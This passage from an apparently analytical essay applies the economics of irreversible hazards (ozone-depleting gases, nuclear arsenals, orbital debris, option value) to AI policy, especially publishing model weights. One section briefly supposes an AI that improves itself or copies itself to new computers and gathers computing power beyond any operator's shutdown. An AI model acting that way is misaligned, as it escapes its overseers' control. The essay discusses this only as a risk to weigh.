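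Ament and colleagues therefore recommend that software makers keep fixes private until they can deliver them, and shorten the time between finishing a fix and releasing it to all users. This is easiest for a browser that updates itself. A hospital may have to test an update before installing it on equipment that patients depend on, and better AI for the developers who wrote the fix does not protect the hospital during that time.

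## How irreversibility changes the cost of acting late

A government can use the effective lead time to work out how long it can wait, but not what it loses by waiting too long. That loss depends largely on how quickly the hazard disappears once people stop adding to it.

### Damage after the inflow stops

Suppose each unit of a hazard does an amount of damage *d* a year, and the stock is *S* when the inflow stops. If the average lifetime of a unit is τ, the stock shrinks as S·e^(−t/τ). Adding up the damage over all later years gives

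total damage = d × S × τ

The total is the same as if the whole stock had stayed for exactly one lifetime, τ, and then vanished, so it grows without limit as τ does.

Methyl chloroform lasts about five years in the air and CFC-12 about 102. If both did the same damage per tonne each year, grew equally fast and left the same lead time, a government that stopped them one doubling time too late would face twice the stock of each. But each extra tonne of CFC-12 would do damage for about 102 years instead of about five, so the same delay would cause about twenty times as much damage.

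Economists usually give less weight to damage that comes later. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, uses a version that allows for this:

total damage = d × S / (r + δ − α)

Here *r* is the yearly discount rate, δ is the share of the stock that disappears each year (1/τ), and α is the yearly growth in the damage each unit does. If *r* and α are both zero, the total is again d·S·τ. The table gives the total as a multiple of the first year's damage, with α at zero.

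| Lifetime | No discounting | 1% a year | 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years (methyl chloroform) | 5 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| 52 years (CFC-11) | 52 | 34 | 17 |
| 102 years (CFC-12) | 102 | 50 | 20 |
| No removal | no limit | 100 | 25 |

With discounting, even a permanent hazard does a finite amount of total harm, and at 4% a year it looks only slightly worse than CFC-12. Using that rate is an ethical choice as much as a calculation, because it counts a death fifty years from now as about a seventh of a death today.

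### Removal by nature, by decision or not at all

Natural processes remove CFCs from the atmosphere at a predictable rate that people can't change, but governments decide how long warheads last. The United States once cut its stockpile by 38% in three years, which is the rate you would expect if warheads lasted about six years on average, but governments can also keep them for decades. Starting late therefore does less harm with warheads than with CFCs if leaders eventually decide to disarm, and far more if they don't. Leaders who disarm can also later rearm.

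Published model weights have no reliable means of removal, so in the formula their lifetime has no limit.

A hazard can be reversible even though the harm it does is not. Chlorine levels are falling, but that doesn't bring back anyone who died of skin cancer. The difference is greater for nuclear arsenals, because nearly all the harm would come at once. Nobody knows the yearly chance of nuclear war during the 23 years in which arsenals grew after the test ban, but if it was 1%, the chance of at least one war in that period was about 21%. The later cuts removed most of the warheads, but they would have come too late for the victims of such a war. For a hazard like this, delay matters mainly because it adds to the chance of a disaster, so a delay may have been too risky even if no disaster happened.

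### When stopping the inflow is not enough

Orbital debris can keep increasing even if nothing more is launched. It consists of dead satellites, spent rocket stages and fragments of both. When two large objects collide, they break into many pieces, and each piece can hit something else. The thin upper atmosphere slowly drags objects down, but this takes far longer at high altitudes.

A simple model has three terms. Let *N* be the number of objects in a band of altitudes, *L* the number that launches add each year, and τ the average time before drag removes an object. Twice as many objects have about four times as many collisions, so the number of new fragments grows with the square of *N*:

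dN/dt = L − N/τ + cN²

The constant *c* sets how many fragments collisions produce. With no launches, the debris grows whenever *N* is larger than 1/(cτ). The next table uses an invented lifetime τ of 100 years and an invented *c* of 0.000005, which put the threshold at 2,000 objects.

| Objects | Removed by drag each year | Added by collisions each year | Net change without launches |
|---|---|---|---|
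| 1,000 | 10 | 5 | −5 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 45 | +15 |

The band slowly clears if launches stop at 1,000 objects, but if they stop at 3,000, the debris keeps multiplying until somebody removes more than 1,000 objects. In the model, all objects are alike, although large ones actually produce most of the fragments, and real growth must end when no large objects are left to break up.

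The real low orbits have probably passed their threshold. *Earth Satellite Population Instability*, a 2006 paper by Liou and Johnson of NASA's Johnson Space Center, simulated 200 years with no launches after December 2004 and averaged the results of fifty runs. New fragments replaced the debris that fell out of orbit until about 2055, after which the total rose. The average run had 18.2 collisions, 10.8 of which destroyed the object that was hit. About 60% of these destructive collisions happened between 900 and 1,000 kilometres up. In that band, the number of objects slightly more than tripled and the probability of collisions rose tenfold, which roughly matches the simple model, where collisions grow with the square of the number of objects.

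In this simulation, the number in the crowded band rose from the start, but the total stayed stable for half a century, so anyone watching only the total might have thought the problem was solved.

The European Space Agency (ESA 2026) reached the same result with newer data and a different model. Debris in low orbits would probably increase even if all launches had stopped after 2025, and it also increased in simulations that stopped launches in 2005 or 2014. If launches, explosions and disposal continue as they are, the agency's index of long-term risk will reach four times its first sustainability target. Inactive objects account for 96% of today's index, and spent rocket stages alone for 65%. Operating new satellites more carefully is still worthwhile, because careless launches would make the future much worse, but it leaves most of the existing risk in orbit.

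The warning about orbital debris came early enough for governments to solve the problem by changing how they launched satellites, but they now need a clean-up as well. Kessler, Johnson and colleagues, in *The Kessler Syndrome*, recall a 1978 prediction that debris would grow exponentially from about 2000 even with no net input. The main space agencies agreed on their first joint guidelines in 2002. These aimed to limit new debris, for example by asking operators to clear low orbits within 25 years of the end of a mission. Liou and Johnson concluded that only the removal of large objects could prevent the growth, and in 2006 they knew of no method that was both feasible and affordable. ESA (2025) also considers active removal necessary.

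### A comparable threshold for AI

An AI hazard would have passed such a threshold if it kept growing after people stopped contributing to it. The most discussed possibility is recursive self-improvement. Another is a model that copies itself to new computers and obtains computing power without a human operator.

The evidence so far shows that AI speeds up research that people direct. Lifland and colleagues estimate a 1.7-fold speed-up, which means that without AI, researchers would make progress at about 59% of their present pace. The estimate doesn't measure how fast AI would advance without researchers, which is what matters for a threshold. That speed could be close to zero if a single essential step required a person, even if AI did nearly all the other work. Such steps probably remain, since AI agents still do poorly at open-ended research.

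AI research also depends on data centres, which their operators can switch off. People could therefore remove the hazard of self-improving AI by shutting down the computers, for as long as they controlled them. The hazard would become like debris only if they lost that control, or if so many people ran capable copies that no single decision could stop them all.

Published models already show a weaker form of growth without new inflow, one that still depends on people's work. If every developer stopped releasing weights tomorrow, the danger could grow for some time, because users would continue to write better tools for the existing models and cheaper chips would let more people run them.

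Researchers can estimate the debris threshold because they know the physics of drag and collisions. Nobody has an equally good model of AI research, so a developer could pass a threshold without recognising it.

### The value of keeping an option open

When one choice is permanent and another is reversible, the prospect of learning more favours the reversible one. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed this in 1974, and economists call it the irreversibility effect. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) explains it with a tract of land that its owner can develop now or later. Once developed, the land can't return to its natural state.

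Publishing a model's weights has the same structure. Suppose a developer can publish now or wait a year, and publishing now brings a benefit of 10 in the first year. In the second year, the model has a 70% chance of proving harmless, with a benefit of 50, and a 30% chance of proving dangerous, with a loss of 80. Keeping the model private brings no benefit or loss in either year.

| Choice | First year | Second year, on average | Total |
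|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 | 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 80 = 11 | 21 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then publish | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Wait, learn which it is, publish only if harmless | 0 | 0.7 × 50 = 35 | 35 |

A developer who ignores the chance to learn will publish now, because that is worth 21 and the alternatives are worth 11 and zero. But if a year of testing reveals whether the model is dangerous, waiting is worth 35. Fisher's option value is the difference between waiting with learning and waiting without it, or 35 − 11 = 24. The developer should publish immediately only if the first year's benefit exceeds 24. The argument compares only averages, so it doesn't depend on the developer disliking risk.

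The value of waiting depends heavily on how good the test is. If testing misses half of the dangerous models, the developer will sometimes publish one, and waiting is worth 0.7 × 50 − 0.15 × 80 = 23, barely better than publishing now. If testing reveals nothing, waiting only loses the first year's benefit.

Estimates of option value, the value of being able to wait and learn, vary widely. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, however, option value came to more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

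Economists also dispute how general the effect is. The effect is clearest for all-or-nothing choices like the one above. When people choose how much to do, the prospect of better information later can sometimes justify a larger irreversible commitment now, as several papers since 1980 have argued. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that the critics' conditions are sufficient for the effect but not necessary. They accept two exceptions but consider them unusual.

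### Rules can be hard to reverse too

Regulation also has permanent costs. A factory that replaces its equipment to meet a rule can't get the money back if the hazard turns out to be minor. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, explains that uncertainty is a reason to pollute less now, in case the damage is permanent, but also a reason to invest less in pollution control, in case the investment is wasted.

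Pindyck shows how strong the second reason can be. In one example, ending the emissions of a pollutant costs $2 billion, all of it unrecoverable. The discount rate is 4%, and 2% of the pollutant disappears each year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, a figure that varies unpredictably with a standard deviation of about 20% a year. An ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits favours acting once the damage reaches $16, so the government should already have acted. Including the value of waiting for more information raises that threshold to $32, so the government should wait.

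His formula also shows how the result changes with the pollutant's lifetime:

| Lifetime of the pollutant | Act at this yearly damage per ton, ignoring the value of waiting | Including it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $64 | $128 |
| 50 years | $16 | $32 |
| 100 years | $13 | $27 |
| Permanent | $11 | $21 |

Uncertainty doubles the level of damage that justifies action in every row, but that level is only a sixth as high for a permanent pollutant as for a five-year one. At $20 a ton, the government would be right to wait in all four cases, though only just in the last.

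Waiting has an advantage in this model because adopting the policy commits society to the full $2 billion, whereas another month of inaction adds only one month's emissions. But Pindyck says that treating all the costs as unrecoverable may be extreme, and a rule that a government can cheaply repeal is much less of a commitment. Inaction can also be the bigger commitment when it has lasting consequences within a short time. For example, a developer can publish a model's weights in a day, and a few years of launches can take an orbit past its threshold.

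For AI, the balance therefore depends on the measure. The wait between models that Amodei proposes takes time and money, but a company can resume work afterwards. A ban that causes researchers to leave the field, or a licensing system that only the largest firms can afford, would be harder to undo. If a rule holds back a useful medical tool for a year, patients can also die for lack of it, and those deaths are as irreversible as deaths from misuse.

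The OECD handbook notes that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. Developers can learn much about a model only from public use, so keeping it entirely private may produce little of the information that would justify waiting. A developer that first hosts the model itself can learn from users and still withdraw it.

### Whether people can forget how to build a weapon

In a 1995 article, also a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi disputed the common claim that nobody can uninvent the atomic bomb. They distinguish explicit from tacit knowledge. According to Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, they define explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols and therefore store and copy. Tacit knowledge is the skill and judgement people gain by doing the work or learning from someone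 who has.

The wartime laboratory at Los Alamos needed more than explicit knowledge to build an atomic bomb. The physics was largely known by 1943, but many of the difficulties were practical. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, had guessed that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years after the first plans for the laboratory, its technical staff numbered around 3,000. In 1944 the physicists discovered that plutonium from reactors emitted far more stray neutrons than their early samples had, which ruled out the simple design they had planned. They had to develop a much harder one that compressed the metal with precisely shaped explosives.

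MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of nuclear weapons laboratories and studied how the bomb spread. The Soviet and British programmes began by trying to copy an American design but had to reinvent much of it. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that after a long enough break, perhaps two generations, a country with complete records would still need a large effort to build a bomb again. Inspectors or intelligence agencies might detect that effort before it succeeded.

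They give three reasons for caution about this argument. Everyone now knows that a bomb is possible, which removes a doubt that held back several early programmes. People can learn some of the same skills by working with civilian reactors and conventional explosives. And a group that could buy the nuclear material might need only a crude design, though experts disagree about whether that would work.

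Skill can also fade without anyone intending it. During the testing pause of 1958 to 1961, American designers came to trust their computer programs more, partly because some senior colleagues had left. A later test showed that they had severely underestimated how much ageing affected their weapons. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so few of its working designers can have taken part in a test. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of such skill as one part of making disarmament last, along with dismantling a weapons programme's institutions and material base.

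The argument applies much less to published AI models. A bomb's blueprint is useless without people who can follow it, but a model can work on any suitable computers, even if its users lack the skill to train one. If all training stopped for a generation, developers might well struggle to build new frontier models, but the old ones would still run.

### How far AI hazards are reversible

A company that hosts a model can withdraw it within hours, which makes hosting the most reversible form of AI deployment. But withdrawal doesn't undo the effects of earlier use. Attackers keep any data they used the model to steal and any programs it wrote for them. Other developers may also have trained their own models on its answers. Withdrawal becomes more disruptive as hospitals and businesses come to depend on a model, so a company may hesitate even though withdrawal is technically easy.

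For models with dangerous capabilities, AISI describes the release of weights as creating a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The risk persists, but it need not stay the same size, because the damage a model can do depends on the defences it meets. In Pindyck's formula, better defences make α negative. If copies never disappear and future damage is not discounted, but the danger from each copy falls by a steady rate *a* a year, then

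total damage = d × S / a

Defences that keep improving therefore limit the total damage just as natural removal does. If they halve the danger every year, *a* is 0.69, and the permanent copies do only about 1.4 times the first year's damage in total.

That result depends on the defences reaching everyone. Suppose a tenth of the danger never declines, because some factories and hospitals run old equipment that nobody updates. After twenty years, the total damage is 3.3 times the first year's damage, and it keeps rising by a tenth of the first year's damage every year.

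Old models also become less dangerous at different speeds in different uses. Hacking is probably the most favourable case, since programmers can fix the flaws an old model can exploit, although better tools may make the model more dangerous at first. Help with biological weapons would stay dangerous much longer, because people can't update the human body as they update software. Laboratories would have to develop vaccines and treatments, and governments would have to stockpile them. An old image model may never become less harmful to the people it depicts. It can still produce a sexualised fake of someone years later, and the victim suffers even if software correctly labels the picture as false.
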